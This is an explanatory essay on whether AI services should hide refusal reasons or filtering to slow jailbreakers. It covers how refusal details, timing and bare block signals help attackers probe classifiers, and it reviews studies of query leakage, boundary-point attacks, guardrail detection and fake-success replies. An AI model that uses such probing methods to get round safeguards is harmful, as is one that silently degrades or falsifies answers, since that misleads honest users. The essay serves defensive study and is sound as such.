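# Withholding Refusal Details from AI Users to Hinder Attackers

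## What a refusal can reveal, and the case for saying less

Companies that offer AI systems to the public use safeguards, which are mechanisms that block, reroute or weaken a system's answers to prevent misuse. For example, a service may decline to write malware, pass a question about viruses to a weaker model, or give a less detailed answer than it could. People who want the help that safeguards are meant to prevent look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give that help anyway.

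Safeguards also flag some legitimate requests by mistake, and developers knowingly accept some of these false positives. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes blocking a "safety margin" of mostly harmless requests around its cybersecurity limits so that fewer dangerous ones get past. A precise explanation would often let a legitimate user fix a blocked request in a minute, but an attacker could use the same explanation to get a harmful request past the safeguard.

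Under a computer security rule from the control catalogue of NIST, the US standards agency, error messages should give "information necessary for corrective actions without revealing information that could be exploited" (reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *SI-11 Error Handling*). The rule works only if the two kinds of information can be separated, as they often can in ordinary software. A website can tell a customer that the card number is one digit short without displaying its source code. Separating them is much harder when an AI refuses a request, because the detail an honest user needs in order to change the request may be the same one an attacker wants.

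To reveal less to attackers, a service can withhold its reasons for a refusal, so that the user learns little more than that the request was refused. It can also hide that any filtering took place. The arguments for these two practices overlap, but hiding the filtering needs more justification.

### Where an answer stops

Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and the model writes the refusal as ordinary text. Many services add a classifier, a separate model that reads a request or an answer and decides whether to flag it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system with two classifiers, one for the request and one for the answer as the model produces it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer design with a classifier that judges the answer together with the request.

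When a classifier flags a request, the company decides what the user sees. When a model refuses, it writes the reply itself, so the company controls the wording only as well as it controls the model. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports 895 adversarial trials in which a model had access to a protected value. The value leaked into 52 final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. Because a refusal can still disclose protected material, *BioDisclose* (2026), a test of biomedical safety, scores a reply on what it discloses and gives no credit for an opening disclaimer. These leaks expose the forbidden material itself, whereas the dispute over refusal details is mostly about leaks that reveal where the safeguard's limit lies.

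A programmer who connects to the service directly can often tell which mechanism caused a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's block returns a special code, while a model's own refusal comes as plain text. Google reports separately whether it blocked the prompt or the response. Someone using an app built on such a service sees only what the app passes on.

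Researchers who see only a model's replies have to guess why it refused. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, collected 156,486 answers about political figures from 14 models and counted 3.3% of them as refusals. When clearly different questions got exactly the same wording, they called the refusal "canned" and assumed that a moderation rule had produced it. They attributed refusals with varied wording to the model's training. This method is sensible, but *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found fixed refusal templates in two Llama models whose weights are public and which anyone can run without a company filter, so identical wording is weak evidence that a filter acted. A user who sees a single refusal lacks even that evidence, having no other replies to compare it with.

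### Five levels of disclosure

Suppose a hospital pharmacist is checking a prescription for a common heart medicine, and the dose looks ten times too large. She asks an AI service how much of the drug would kill an adult and how soon the first signs would appear. A safeguard flags the question because a poisoner could ask the same thing.

The pharmacist's case is invented, but live services have rules for similar requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 answers everyday health questions, such as what a lab result means, while "dual-use" toxicology requests (those with both good and harmful uses) go to a less capable model. The pharmacist's question could be classified as either type.

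What she reads depends on how much the service chooses to disclose.

| Level of disclosure | What the service does | What the pharmacist reads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Covert degradation | Deliberately weakens or alters the answer without telling her | "The dangerous amount varies with age, weight and kidney function. Check the product information and monitor the patient." |
| 2. Uniform refusal | Gives the same short refusal whatever the cause, with no sign of which safeguard acted | "Sorry, I can't help with that." |
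| 3. Notice that a safeguard acted | Reports the block and nothing more | "A safety filter blocked this request." |
| 4. Category of the block | Adds the policy area | "A safety filter blocked this request. Category: toxic substances." |
| 5. Specific reason | Explains what in the request caused the block | "A safety filter blocked this request because it asks for a fatal amount and mentions no patient. You can ask about treating an overdose." |

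With covert degradation, she does not know that the model has held anything back. The reply looks like a cautious system's best effort, and she may conclude that the model does not know the figure. A more aggressive variant is the false-success reply, a harmless answer disguised as the forbidden one so that the attacker stops trying. In her case, that would be a plausible but wrong number, which a pharmacist might act on, so the reply is harmless only if the reader is an attacker.

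Outsiders have trouble detecting this level. Noels and colleagues measured what they call soft censorship as the omission of points that most other models mention. They warn that it is often impossible to tell whether an omission is intentional.

A user who gets a uniform refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. But uniformity is harder to achieve than it sounds. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* collected 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o, of which 72% were identical, and even this model sometimes opened with sympathy before the standard wording when the question was emotional. The same paper notes that newer models vary their wording and give reasons. If a model normally explains its refusals, a sudden flat "can't help with that" suggests to the user that something other than the model produced it.

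For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic at first told developers that they would receive a code and no further message when a classifier blocked a request, and left them to write their own text for users. A bare notice can leave users guessing about the cause, as in a thread on the support forum of the coding tool Cursor, *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*. A user pasted in a notice that cited Anthropic's usage policy, and the reply contained only a guess and a story about someone else's game whose code used words like "explode".

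A service can also soften the notice with a visible fallback, where it passes the flagged request to a less capable model and tells the user so. The pharmacist would then see a message that the model had switched, followed by the weaker model's answer.

Developers now commonly receive a category with a refusal. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five, including "cyber" and "bio", each with a short generic explanation. The category and explanation fields both stay empty when a refusal fits no named category. Google's codes range from prohibited content to "other" and "unspecified". The same service may therefore disclose the category of one refusal and give only a bare notice for the next. A category tells the pharmacist roughly why she was refused, but not what to change. It may still help her find the cause, which could be a document she attached, because Anthropic says its classifiers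 check everything the model reads, including files and search results.

Only the specific reason lets her fix the question at once, by mentioning her patient, and get her answer. A poisoner who reads the same sentence learns just as much from it. For him it is a probing signal, which is anything in a service's reply that shows an attacker how close an attempt came to passing a safeguard. The timing of a block can also be a probing signal. A service can block an answer before any output or partway through, and an answer that breaks off in the middle reveals something about where the problem began, however terse the notice that follows.

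### The argument for keeping back the reasons

The security case for saying less is rarely set out step by step. It needs at least these premises:

1. Attackers retry after a refusal.
2. Detail in the refusal reduces the number of tries they need.
3. They cannot get the same information elsewhere.
4. The delay is worth more than what honest users lose.

A service should withhold the detail if all four hold. If one fails for some users or subjects, the argument fails at least for them.

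The first premise is modest, and Anthropic's pricing already relies on it. The company charges for some refusals that arrive before any output, and says it does so to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. A small fee per refusal would be pointless against people who try once and leave. But the poisoner may give up after one refusal, while an organised group may automate thousands of attempts, and a policy aimed at the group may do nothing about the poisoner. The relevant evidence for this premise is how live services operate.

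Premise 2 is a quantitative claim. We can work out in theory how much faster a search goes when each failure carries a hint. Controlled experiments can then vary the feedback an attacker receives and compare the attack success rate, the share of harmful test goals on which the scorers count the attack as a success. The important measure is the difference in that rate between one level of disclosure and the next. A plain yes or no might already give an attacker most of what he needs, in which case withholding the category and the reason would hinder him very little.

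The third premise depends heavily on what "the same information" means. Anthropic has published a long list of cybersecurity tasks in four groups, from prohibited to benign, and says whether it intends to block or allow each. Anyone who has read the list learns almost nothing from a refusal labeled only "cyber", and an attacker presumably already knew what he was asking about. But the list does not show how the classifier will treat a particular request, and a specific reason might. The premise is therefore much easier to defend when applied to specific reasons than to categories. Theory is relevant to the premise because an attacker may be able to reconstruct a withheld reason from a series of plain refusals. A survey of what live services already disclose is also relevant.

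Experiments can estimate how long vague refusals delay attackers, and user studies can estimate how much they hinder honest users, but the two are hard to weigh against each other because they are measured in different units. The value of a delay also depends on what the defender does with it. A company gains more if it uses the time to spot the attacker's account or close the gap than if it only waits. A company that only waits loses even that smaller gain if a successful attacker publishes the technique, because others can then copy it without having to search for one. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity accounts for this by giving any technique that is already public the top score for discoverability. The value of a delay depends on the subject too. Delaying someone who is building a weapon by a week could justify annoying a great many biologists, but the same delay is worth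 little when the information is a figure printed in a pharmacology handbook.

### The further premise for hiding the filter

Nothing so far supports covert degradation. The four premises are about detail, and a uniform refusal already contains next to none. To justify hiding the filtering itself, a defender has to add:

5. Even the bare fact of a block is a useful signal to an attacker.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay mostly critical of the practice, gives the clearest reasoning for this premise. Many automated attacks make a large number of attempts and use the result of each to choose the next. A visible block makes each failure unambiguous. If the only sign of failure is that the model does the task slightly worse, the attacker has to judge the quality of each answer, which is slower and less certain. Anthropic gave a version of this argument ("Visible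 safeguards can be probed") for an invisible safeguard on Claude Fable 5, in the June 2026 statement that withdrew it (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*).

The most direct evidence on premise 5 comes from experiments in which the attacker's feedback is reduced to a yes or no, or is false. The more an attacker can do with the bare fact of a block, the less a service gains by announcing the block and withholding only the reasons. Strong evidence for premise 5 would therefore help the case for hiding the filter but hurt the case for announcing blocks without explaining them, which is awkward for anyone defending both practices.

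The argument also depends more on premise 4 once the filter is hidden. A pharmacist who reads "Sorry, I can't help with that" calls a poisons centre. If she reads a vague but fluent answer instead, she may not call, and she cannot report a false positive she never noticed. Studies of users can help estimate the size of that loss, but whether a company may impose it without telling her is a separate question that measurements of attackers cannot settle.

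The concealment also has to work, because an attacker who can check a weak answer will soon discover that it is poor and learn as much from it as he would from a block. A lethal dose is easy to check against a reference book, but it is much harder to judge whether a long piece of code is as good as the model could have made it, especially for someone who has never seen the model at full strength.

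## Theory: how much an informative error message helps someone searching for a gap

Wi-Fi Protected Setup lets people join a home wireless network by typing an eight-digit PIN, often printed on the router's label, instead of a long password. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry body, introduced it in 2007, and by 2011 nearly every major router maker sold devices that had it. Eight digits give 100 million combinations, but Viehböck (2011) showed in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* that an attacker needed at most 11,000 tries to find the PIN.

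Some of the reduction comes from the last digit, which is a checksum that the device calculates from the other seven to catch typing mistakes. An attacker can calculate it too, so there are only ten million valid PINs to try.

The rest comes from how the router rejects a wrong PIN. It checks the first four digits and then the last four, and it sends a failure message as soon as one half is wrong. If the message comes at the earlier step, the first half is wrong. If it comes at the later step, the first half is right and the problem is in the second. An attacker can therefore finish one half before he starts on the other:

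- The first four digits have 10^4 = 10,000 possibilities.
- The last four have 10^3 = 1,000, because the checksum fixes one of them.
- Together that makes 10^4 + 10^3 = 11,000 tries at most.

If the router had revealed only that the PIN was wrong, and not which half, the attacker would have had to try every first half with every second half, for a total of 10^4 × 10^3 = 10^7 combinations. At 1.3 seconds a try, the speed Viehböck assumes, 11,000 tries take just under four hours and ten million take about five months. The CERT Coordination Center's official warning, *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), also gives the 11,000 figure. CERT knew of no practical fix and advised owners to switch the PIN feature off.

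The router sent the same failure message whichever half was wrong, but the attacker learned which half it was from the step at which the message arrived. The timing of an AI service's refusal can leak information in the same way.

More detailed feedback would have helped the attacker even more. If the router had confirmed one digit at a time, the attacker would have needed at most ten tries for each of the seven free digits, or 70 in all. In general, guessing a secret with k parts and n options for each part takes up to n^k tries if the attacker learns only that a guess failed, but about n × k if the attacker learns which part failed.

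These numbers are dramatic, but a PIN is an unusual secret because a wrong guess gives no hint about which PIN to try next. A bare "no" rules out only one combination in ten million. With an AI service, an attacker can change one part of a request, keep the rest the same and see whether the outcome changes, so he learns much more from a bare "no".

### A filter with ten features

Suppose a filter looks at ten features of a request and blocks the request if it has any of three forbidden ones. The attacker knows the ten features but not which three are forbidden.

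If each refusal names one feature that caused the block, the attacker can send a request with all ten features, remove the named one, and try again. After three blocked tries he knows all three features that cause a block, and his fourth request gets through.

If the service gives only a yes or no, he can send ten requests with one feature each and note which ones fail. That takes ten tries, and he cannot count on doing better. Ten features make 2^10 = 1,024 possible lists of forbidden features, and ten yes-or-no answers can tell apart exactly 1,024 cases. (If he somehow knew that the list had three entries, only 120 lists would be possible, and seven answers might do.)

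Now suppose the service uses covert degradation, so a blocked request gets a weaker answer and no notice. The attacker has to judge from the quality of the answer whether the filter acted, and he judges correctly 70% of the time. One test per feature no longer settles anything. He can repeat each test and go with the majority of his verdicts, which makes him right 78% of the time with three repeats and 84% with five. With 15 repeats, the chance that at least eight verdicts are correct is

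P = Σ C(15, i) × 0.7^i × 0.3^(15−i), summed over i = 8 to 15, ≈ 0.95.

Ten features at 15 repeats each come to 150 tries.

That figure could be too low or too high. If each feature's verdict is 95% reliable, all ten are right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and an attacker who wants 95% confidence in the whole list needs about 39 repeats per feature, or 390 tries. But he can save effort if he stops testing a feature as soon as one verdict leads the other by four. This takes about nine repeats per feature on average and is slightly more reliable than a fixed 15.

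The result depends heavily on the 70%, which is an assumption:

| How often a reader judges an answer correctly | Repeats per feature for 95% reliability | Tries for ten features | How often an honest user who asks once misjudges the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the block is visible) | 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 90% | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| 70% | 15 | 150 | 30% |
| 60% | about 67 | about 670 | 40% |
| 50% | no number is enough | no limit | 50% |

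Vagueness lengthens the attacker's search without making it impossible. In this example, withholding the reasons makes the search about three times as long, and hiding the block multiplies that by another 15. Repetition stops helping only when the attacker can do no better than a coin toss at telling a weakened answer from a full one. A service would struggle to make the two that hard to tell apart, because such a weakened answer either withholds very little or contains errors that the reader discovers only by relying on it.

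The noise that slows the attacker also misleads honest users, who are less able to correct for it. The attacker can recover his accuracy by repeating his queries. The pharmacist asks only once and misjudges the answer 30% of the time, which can also mean distrusting a good one. The 30% figure probably understates her error rate because, unlike the attacker, she isn't looking for signs of a filter.

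These results depend on assumptions that can easily fail for real safeguards. The example assumes that each forbidden feature triggers a block by itself. A real classifier judges the request as a whole, and two features may be harmless separately but forbidden together. Ten features make 45 pairs, so an attacker who learns only whether a request was blocked has far more to test, while a specific reason would identify the pair at once. Withholding reasons would then increase the attacker's work by much more than a factor of three.

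The arithmetic for hidden blocks also assumes that the attacker's errors are independent. If the service always returns the same weakened answer, or if he always misjudges it in the same way, 15 repeats teach him no more than one, and covert degradation would work better than the table indicates. It would be less effective for answers he can easily check, which would put him near the table's top row.

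The example also assumes that the stated reason is accurate. A classifier produces a score, and a separate step has to turn that score into an explanation, which could be wrong. A wrong explanation would mislead the attacker about which feature of the request to change, but it would mislead the pharmacist too.

The most important assumption is that the attacker can do without the three features and still get what he wants. If the filter detects the dangerous content itself, a precise reason helps him little, because only requests he has no interest in making will pass. Reasons help attackers when the filter reacts to something they can change without loss, such as whether the request mentions a patient. A company with a crude filter therefore has more reason to be secretive about it than one with a well-aimed filter, but it also wrongly refuses more users, who need an explanation.

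None of this arithmetic can supply the 70%. Finding out how well attackers do when their feedback is vague or false requires experiments on language models.

### Login pages

Web developers have long faced a small version of this trade-off. A login can fail because the account does not exist or because the password is wrong. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises sites to give the same generic message in both cases, such as "invalid user ID or password".

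The reasoning is the same as for the two halves of the PIN. In another invented example, an attacker has 10,000 email addresses, 100 of which have accounts on the site, and a list of 50 common passwords. With a generic message, he has to try every password on every address, for a total of 500,000 tries. If the site reports "no such account", one try per address finds the 100 real accounts, and trying the other 49 passwords on each of them brings the total to 14,900.

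A generic login error hides which accounts exist only if the rest of the site doesn't reveal them, and often it does. A registration form may show that an address is already taken. A password reset page may show different messages for registered and unregistered addresses. Some servers check a password only when the account exists, so they take slightly longer to reject a login attempt for a real account. If a site locks accounts after five failed attempts, and only real accounts can be locked, a lockout reveals that the account exists. OWASP's advice therefore covers reset and registration pages and response times as well as the login form.

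The generic message inconveniences legitimate users even if no other page reveals which addresses have accounts. A customer who has forgotten which of her two addresses she used will keep retyping a correct password, because the message doesn't identify the address as the problem. If the registration form reveals which addresses have accounts, the site inconveniences her without hiding that information from attackers. An AI company has the same problem if it writes vague refusals but its error codes or documentation reveal what the refusals withhold.

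### Secrecy that buys time

In the 19th century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Claude Shannon later restated this as "the enemy knows the system". Cryptographers accept the principle and use "security through obscurity" as a criticism. By that standard, a safeguard is bad if it works only while attackers don't know its limits.

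This is a serious objection, but it applies imperfectly to AI safeguards. A cipher's secrecy rests in a short key that the owner can replace in a moment. An AI safeguard has no equivalent, because its limits lie in a trained classifier that the company cannot replace so quickly, and every answer the service gives reveals a little about them. To satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, the classifier would have to catch harmful requests even from someone who had his own copy to practise on. That is difficult for a statistical model, which misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones.

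The better argument for vague refusals is that they delay attackers, which helps only if someone uses the extra time. The Wi-Fi case shows how much time a defender can gain. Viehböck, who found the flaw, also calculated how long the 11,000 tries would take if routers temporarily stopped accepting PINs after several failures. A one-minute pause after every three failures lengthens the search from four hours to 2.7 days, and an hour's pause after every five lengthens it to 92 days. Technicolor, one of the affected manufacturers, told the CERT Coordination Center that its routers already paused for five minutes after five retries and that a full search would take about 189 hours, or roughly eight days. Maccari and Rosi, in *Re-Breaking Wireless Protected Setup*, also observe that increasing the delay between attempts can mitigate the attack.

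Viehböck was not much reassured by his own figures. He pointed out that a router typically runs for months, so a determined attacker might still get in. If nobody is watching, the attacker can continue for the full 92 days.

Technicolor also promised that after ten wrong PINs the router would lock until its owner reset it. An attacker with ten tries has a one in a thousand chance of getting even the first half right, and then has to wait for the owner to reset the router. Here the delay helps somewhat, because it gives the owner a chance to notice that something is wrong. But locks hurt owners too. On one Linksys model that Viehböck tested, the PIN feature stopped working after somewhere between 2 and 150 failures and had not come back several hours later, which he considered a bug. Anyone who wanted to annoy the owner could have triggered it on purpose.

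Vague messages and limits on tries also strengthen each other. With an hour's pause after every five failures, the search takes at most 92 days if the failure message is the informative one. If the message revealed nothing about the halves, trying all ten million PINs would take about 228 years. Neither measure alone comes close to that. A company that withholds refusal details but allows unlimited free attempts gives up most of the benefit.

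With the ten-feature filter, replacing reasons with a bare yes or no gives no additional warning to a company that watches for attackers by counting blocked requests. An attacker who receives reasons triggers three blocks before he has the full list. With a yes or no he makes ten requests, but seven pass and look innocent, so he still triggers only three blocks. Under covert degradation he repeats each test 15 times, which triggers the filter 45 times. A rule that suspended accounts after 20 flagged requests would catch him only under covert degradation, assuming he did not spread his tests over several accounts.

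So hiding the block helps a watchful defender in a way that withholding reasons may not. But the same rule would also suspend honest users who keep asking because, without a notice, they cannot tell that anything is wrong.

### Rules that people adapt to

Computer scientists who research strategic classification study a milder form of the problem, in which the people facing a rule are applicants rather than attackers. They study how a decision-maker should set a rule when people will spend money or effort changing their behaviour to pass it. For example, when a bank scores loan requests, some applicants open another credit card because they believe it will raise their score.

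Most of this work assumes that everyone knows the rule. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when the decision-maker keeps it secret. Such secrecy is rarely complete. The German credit-scoring company SCHUFA does not publish its formula, so volunteers pooled their own scores to try to reconstruct it.

In Ghalme and colleagues' model, a firm assumes that applicants will know its rule and game it, so it sets the bar a little higher than it otherwise would. It then hides the rule. Each applicant infers an approximate rule from some past decisions, such as those their friends received, and adjusts to it. The price of opacity is the firm's error rate when applicants work from their guesses minus its error rate when they know the real rule. A positive price means that the firm makes more mistakes when it hides the rule.

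The raised bar causes the trouble, because the firm expects qualified applicants to make the extra effort to clear it, and when the bar is secret some of them fall short or never try. Ghalme and colleagues prove that secrecy changes outcomes in only one direction, from approval by the open firm to rejection by the secretive one. Some of the people affected are unqualified, and rejecting them is a gain. Let G be their share of the population, L the share who are qualified but rejected because of secrecy, and e the open firm's error rate. Secrecy can help only by correcting the open firm's mistakes, so G is at most e. If secrecy changes the outcome for more than 2e of the population, then L + G > 2e, so L exceeds G and the price of opacity is positive.

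In a simulation with a single score, hiding the decision rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few past decisions. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen a hundred, even though their guesses about the rule were by then almost right. Small errors matter this much because people change their figures just enough to pass the threshold they expect, so they are still refused if the real one is slightly higher. With 20,222 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper and simulated applicants, the increase was about 9 points with few examples and still about 4 points with 4,096. One simulated borrower would have got her loan on her true figures, but she changed them because most of the neighbours she could observe had been refused, and she lost the loan as a result.

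Ghalme and colleagues recommend transparency whenever secrecy reduces accuracy, but they also give a case in which secrecy consistently improves it. A firm that can predict how applicants will guess can avoid the loss of accuracy by designing its rule around those guesses. The paper assumes a firm that keeps its rule secret without anticipating the guesses, which is plausible but not the only possibility.

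The comparison with AI safeguards is closest when a company deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a safety margin, as Anthropic does for cybersecurity. This raises the bar for legitimate users, some of whom could clear it by adding context if they knew that would help. The comparison is weakest in how it weighs errors. A bank that aims for accuracy treats approving a bad loan and refusing a good customer as equal mistakes, but giving someone a recipe for a pathogen is far worse than wasting a biologist's afternoon.

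Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024) count the two errors separately in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*. They study tests that measure a single score, where raising the score takes effort in proportion to the increase. Candidates share a belief about where the pass mark might be, and the examiner may narrow that belief with any true statement. Two results hold whatever the candidates believe, provided they consider the real pass mark possible and it is no lower than the true standard. Saying nothing never lets through more unqualified candidates than announcing the pass mark does, and announcing the pass mark never fails more qualified candidates than any other policy does.

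Applied to refusals, the theorems imply that someone who cares only about stopping attackers should prefer silence to full disclosure, while someone who cares only about honest users should prefer the reverse. They do not show how large either effect is or how to weigh one against the other.

Saying nothing is not always the best choice, even for the examiner who cares only about unqualified candidates. Cohen and colleagues give an example, restated here in exam marks. The true standard is 30 and the pass mark is 50. One candidate would score 0 without extra work and another would score 40. Both believe there is a 20% chance that the pass mark is 10, a 10% chance that it is 50 and a 70% chance that it is 70. Passing is worth as much to them as the effort of gaining 100 marks.

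| What the examiner announces | What the weak candidate does | What the strong candidate does |
|---|---|---|
| "The pass mark is 50" | Works up to 50 and passes | Works up to 50 and passes |
| Nothing | Works up to 70 to be safe and passes | Works up to 70 to be safe and passes |
| "The pass mark is 10 or 50" | Bets on 10, works up to 10 and fails | Adds ten marks to be safe and passes |

The partial announcement is true, and it sorts the two candidates perfectly by encouraging the weak one to make a bad bet. Finding the best announcement is computationally intractable (NP-hard) for arbitrary beliefs, but Cohen and colleagues give an efficient method for candidates who consider every possible pass mark equally likely.

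A more basic obstacle to applying the exam example to AI services is that the weak candidate sits the exam only once, while attackers who probe a safeguard try again and again. If the candidate could resit the exam the next morning, he would know that the mark was 50, and the examiner's careful wording would have helped for only one day.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, allow for learning over time. In their model, the decision-maker can change the rule after every applicant, and applicants see only earlier rules and respond to a weighted average of them. Applicants' outdated information can hurt the decision-maker too, which matters for a company that might hope to leave attackers with an outdated picture by updating its safeguard often. Compared with revealing the current rule, hiding it can multiply the number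 of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly old rules fade from memory. At γ = 0.9, that is a factor of ten. Under other conditions, the factor is the number of different starting profiles that applicants can make look identical. These are worst-case results for decision-makers who use no randomness, and they assume that some fixed rule would have classified everybody correctly. They show that hiding a rule can backfire badly, but they don't show that it usually does.

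In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) study a decision-maker who announces a set of possible rules and privately picks one. Their example is an employer who tells applicants that the interview will test either problem-solving or algorithms. Applicants who want to be certain of passing have to prepare for both, which takes little effort for somebody already good at both and may take too much for somebody who is not. Hikri and Rosenfeld find that the most accurate policy generally lies between full disclosure and full ambiguity. They also prove that, for a given rule, adding possibilities to the announced set never reduces the effort qualified people need to be sure of passing, and may increase it.

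That model depends entirely on people being cautious enough to act only when they are sure to pass under every rule in the set. Job applicants with one interview may well be that cautious, but an attacker who can try again for a few cents has no reason to be. This kind of ambiguity would therefore mostly burden people who ask once and need the answer to be right.

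## Controlled experiments: what happens when the attacker's feedback is reduced or falsified

The most direct test of vague refusals would set the same attackers against the same safeguard, vary only how much the refusals reveal, and compare how often the attackers succeed and how many tries they need. None of the studies discussed here did that. Some gave attackers more information than a refusal contains, some gave them only a yes or no, and one replaced refusals with fake successes, so their results are only indirect evidence about refusal wording.

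### Replies that leak more

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, came closest to measuring how much extra detail helps an attacker. They tested seven language models against three kinds of attack: jailbreaks, attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions, and attempts to recover text that a model had been trained to forget. In one condition, the attacker saw only the text of each reply. In the others, the attacker also saw the probabilities the model had assigned to its words, the reasoning it wrote before answering, or both.

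Attacks needed about a thousand queries when attackers saw only the text, about a hundred when they also saw the probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw the reasoning. These round figures come from the paper's summary. Its results section reports a smaller but still large combined effect, roughly a factor of ten.

The extra information helped only attacks that used each reply to choose the next request. Attacks that ignored earlier replies needed far more queries and could not make full use of the leaked information. Withholding reasons for refusals therefore does not slow attackers who ignore the replies.

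Kaneko and Baldwin also propose a formula for the fewest queries an attack can need:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

Here ε is the chance of failure the attacker will accept, and I is the information, in bits, that one reply leaks about whether the attack works. For ε = 5%, log₂(20) is about 4.3, so the attacker would need at least 430 queries if each reply leaks 0.01 bits, or at least 43 if each leaks 0.1 bits.

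The formula fails as a strict minimum in a simple case. A reply that answered a yes-or-no question with certainty would leak one bit, and the attacker would need only one query, but the formula gives a minimum of five. The tests support the relation better than the proof does. Among attacks that learned from replies, doubling the leaked information roughly halved the number of queries on all seven models.

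The attacker could read the text of every refusal in all four conditions, so the study did not measure how much that text helped. The closest thing to a specific reason is the visible reasoning, where a model may work out why it should decline. But reasoning can run to many paragraphs and cover much else, so a one-line reason presumably reveals less. The fall from a thousand queries to a few dozen therefore probably overstates how much a one-line reason could help an attacker.

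### A bare yes or no

An attacker who is given no reason for a refusal still knows whether the safeguard blocked him. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute found that this signal alone was enough to defeat some of the strongest classifiers that AI companies had deployed, though the attack required a large number of flagged requests. Image-recognition researchers had already shown in the late 2010s that an attacker who saw only the label a classifier gave each picture could still find pictures that it mislabeled.

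The Institute's result supports the premise that a block is a useful signal to an attacker even when no reason is given. It doesn't show that giving reasons is harmless, since the same attack might have needed fewer tries if the attacker had seen them. Davies and colleagues conclude that companies need to monitor requests in batches as well as judge each one individually.

A uniform refusal is also meant to hide whether a separate filter or the model itself declined the request. *Behind the Refusal* (2026), the security company Mindgard's account of its research with Lancaster University, reports that 40 prompts were enough to detect a hidden guardrail in all 162 test configurations. Mindgard sells products in this area, and the researchers set up the test systems themselves. Still, the result suggests that using the same refusal for every cause may not prevent outsiders from telling the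 causes apart.

### Replies that fake success

If even revealing whether an attempt succeeded helps attackers too much, the remaining option is to falsify that information. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, built ProAct, a system that sends suspected attackers replies that falsely suggest their attack worked. They argue that ordinary refusals help attackers, who can reliably tell from them when an attempt has failed.

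The paper's evidence for that argument is a small experiment in its appendix. A filter refused 88% of an automated attack's requests at the first step, but every attack had succeeded by the fifth. For comparison, the right-hand column below shows how often an attacker would succeed if he learned nothing and had a 12% chance at every step.

| Step | Attacks that had succeeded by then | Expected from a constant 12% chance |
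|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 2 | 26% | 23% |
| 3 | 36% | 32% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 5 | 100% | 47% |

For the first three steps, the attack does only slightly better than retrying blindly would. The jump at the fourth step looks like learning, but the experiment has no comparison group that retried without seeing the refusals. The caption also describes the sample as "successful" attacks, and if Zhao and colleagues left out the attacks that never got through, the last figure had to be 100%. The experiment shows that a filter can look strong on the first try and weak by the fifth, but it is much weaker evidence that seeing the refusals helped the attack succeed.

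ProAct works in three steps:

1. A language model reads each reply and decides whether the protected model has refused. If it hasn't, the user gets the reply unchanged.
2. If it has, a second model receives a summary of the topic, in at most five words, and writes a fake answer. It never sees the request itself, which makes it less likely to write something harmful by accident.
3. A third model judges whether the fake would pass for detailed, harmful help. If not, its reasons go back to the second model, which tries again until the fake passes or the budget runs out.

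In the third step, the defence speeds up its own search with the kind of specific feedback it denies to attackers. This seems to work well. With no restriction on the type of fake, 91% passed the judge, after about two attempts on average.

Zhao and colleagues tried this on six models, from small ones that anyone can download to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The attackers were four research programs that automate jailbreaking, called PAIR, TAP, DAGR and X-Teaming. Each uses a language model to judge every reply and stops when the judge reports success. The harmful goals came from four standard benchmarks. The table averages the published attack success rates over all models and benchmarks.

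| Attack program | With ordinary refusals | With false-success replies |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

Overall, fake replies lowered the attacks' success rate by an average of 43 percentage points. The drop ranged from 11 points for GPT-5-mini to 61 for Qwen-7B, a small open model, mostly because their starting rates differed. The rate fell from 19% to 8% for GPT-5-mini and from 86% to 25% for Qwen-7B, so the two reductions are fairly close in proportion.

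The paper's headline figure, a reduction of "up to 94%", is its best result, in which TAP's success rate against Qwen-7B on one benchmark fell from 94% to zero. The weakest results were against X-Teaming, whose success rate fell only from 97% to 78% against the same model on another benchmark, and from 79% to 69% against the small Llama model on a third. X-Teaming attacks through a whole conversation instead of separate requests, and it was the strongest of the four programs both with and without the defence.

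To save money, Zhao and colleagues used 100 of the 3,817 goals in AIR-Bench, one of the benchmarks, for most tests. On those 100, fake replies cut X-Teaming's success rate against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS from 89% to 11%. On the full set, they cut it from 89% to 30%, which is still a large effect, but the remaining success rate was nearly three times that in the smaller sample.

### Why the attacks stop

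Fake replies work by reducing the number of attempts a safeguard has to block. An attacker with a constant 12% chance per try, as in the right-hand column of the table of steps, gets through within five tries 47% of the time. If the first blocked try returns a fake reply that convinces him to stop, he succeeds only when his first try gets through, which is 12% of the time, even though the filter is no more accurate than before.

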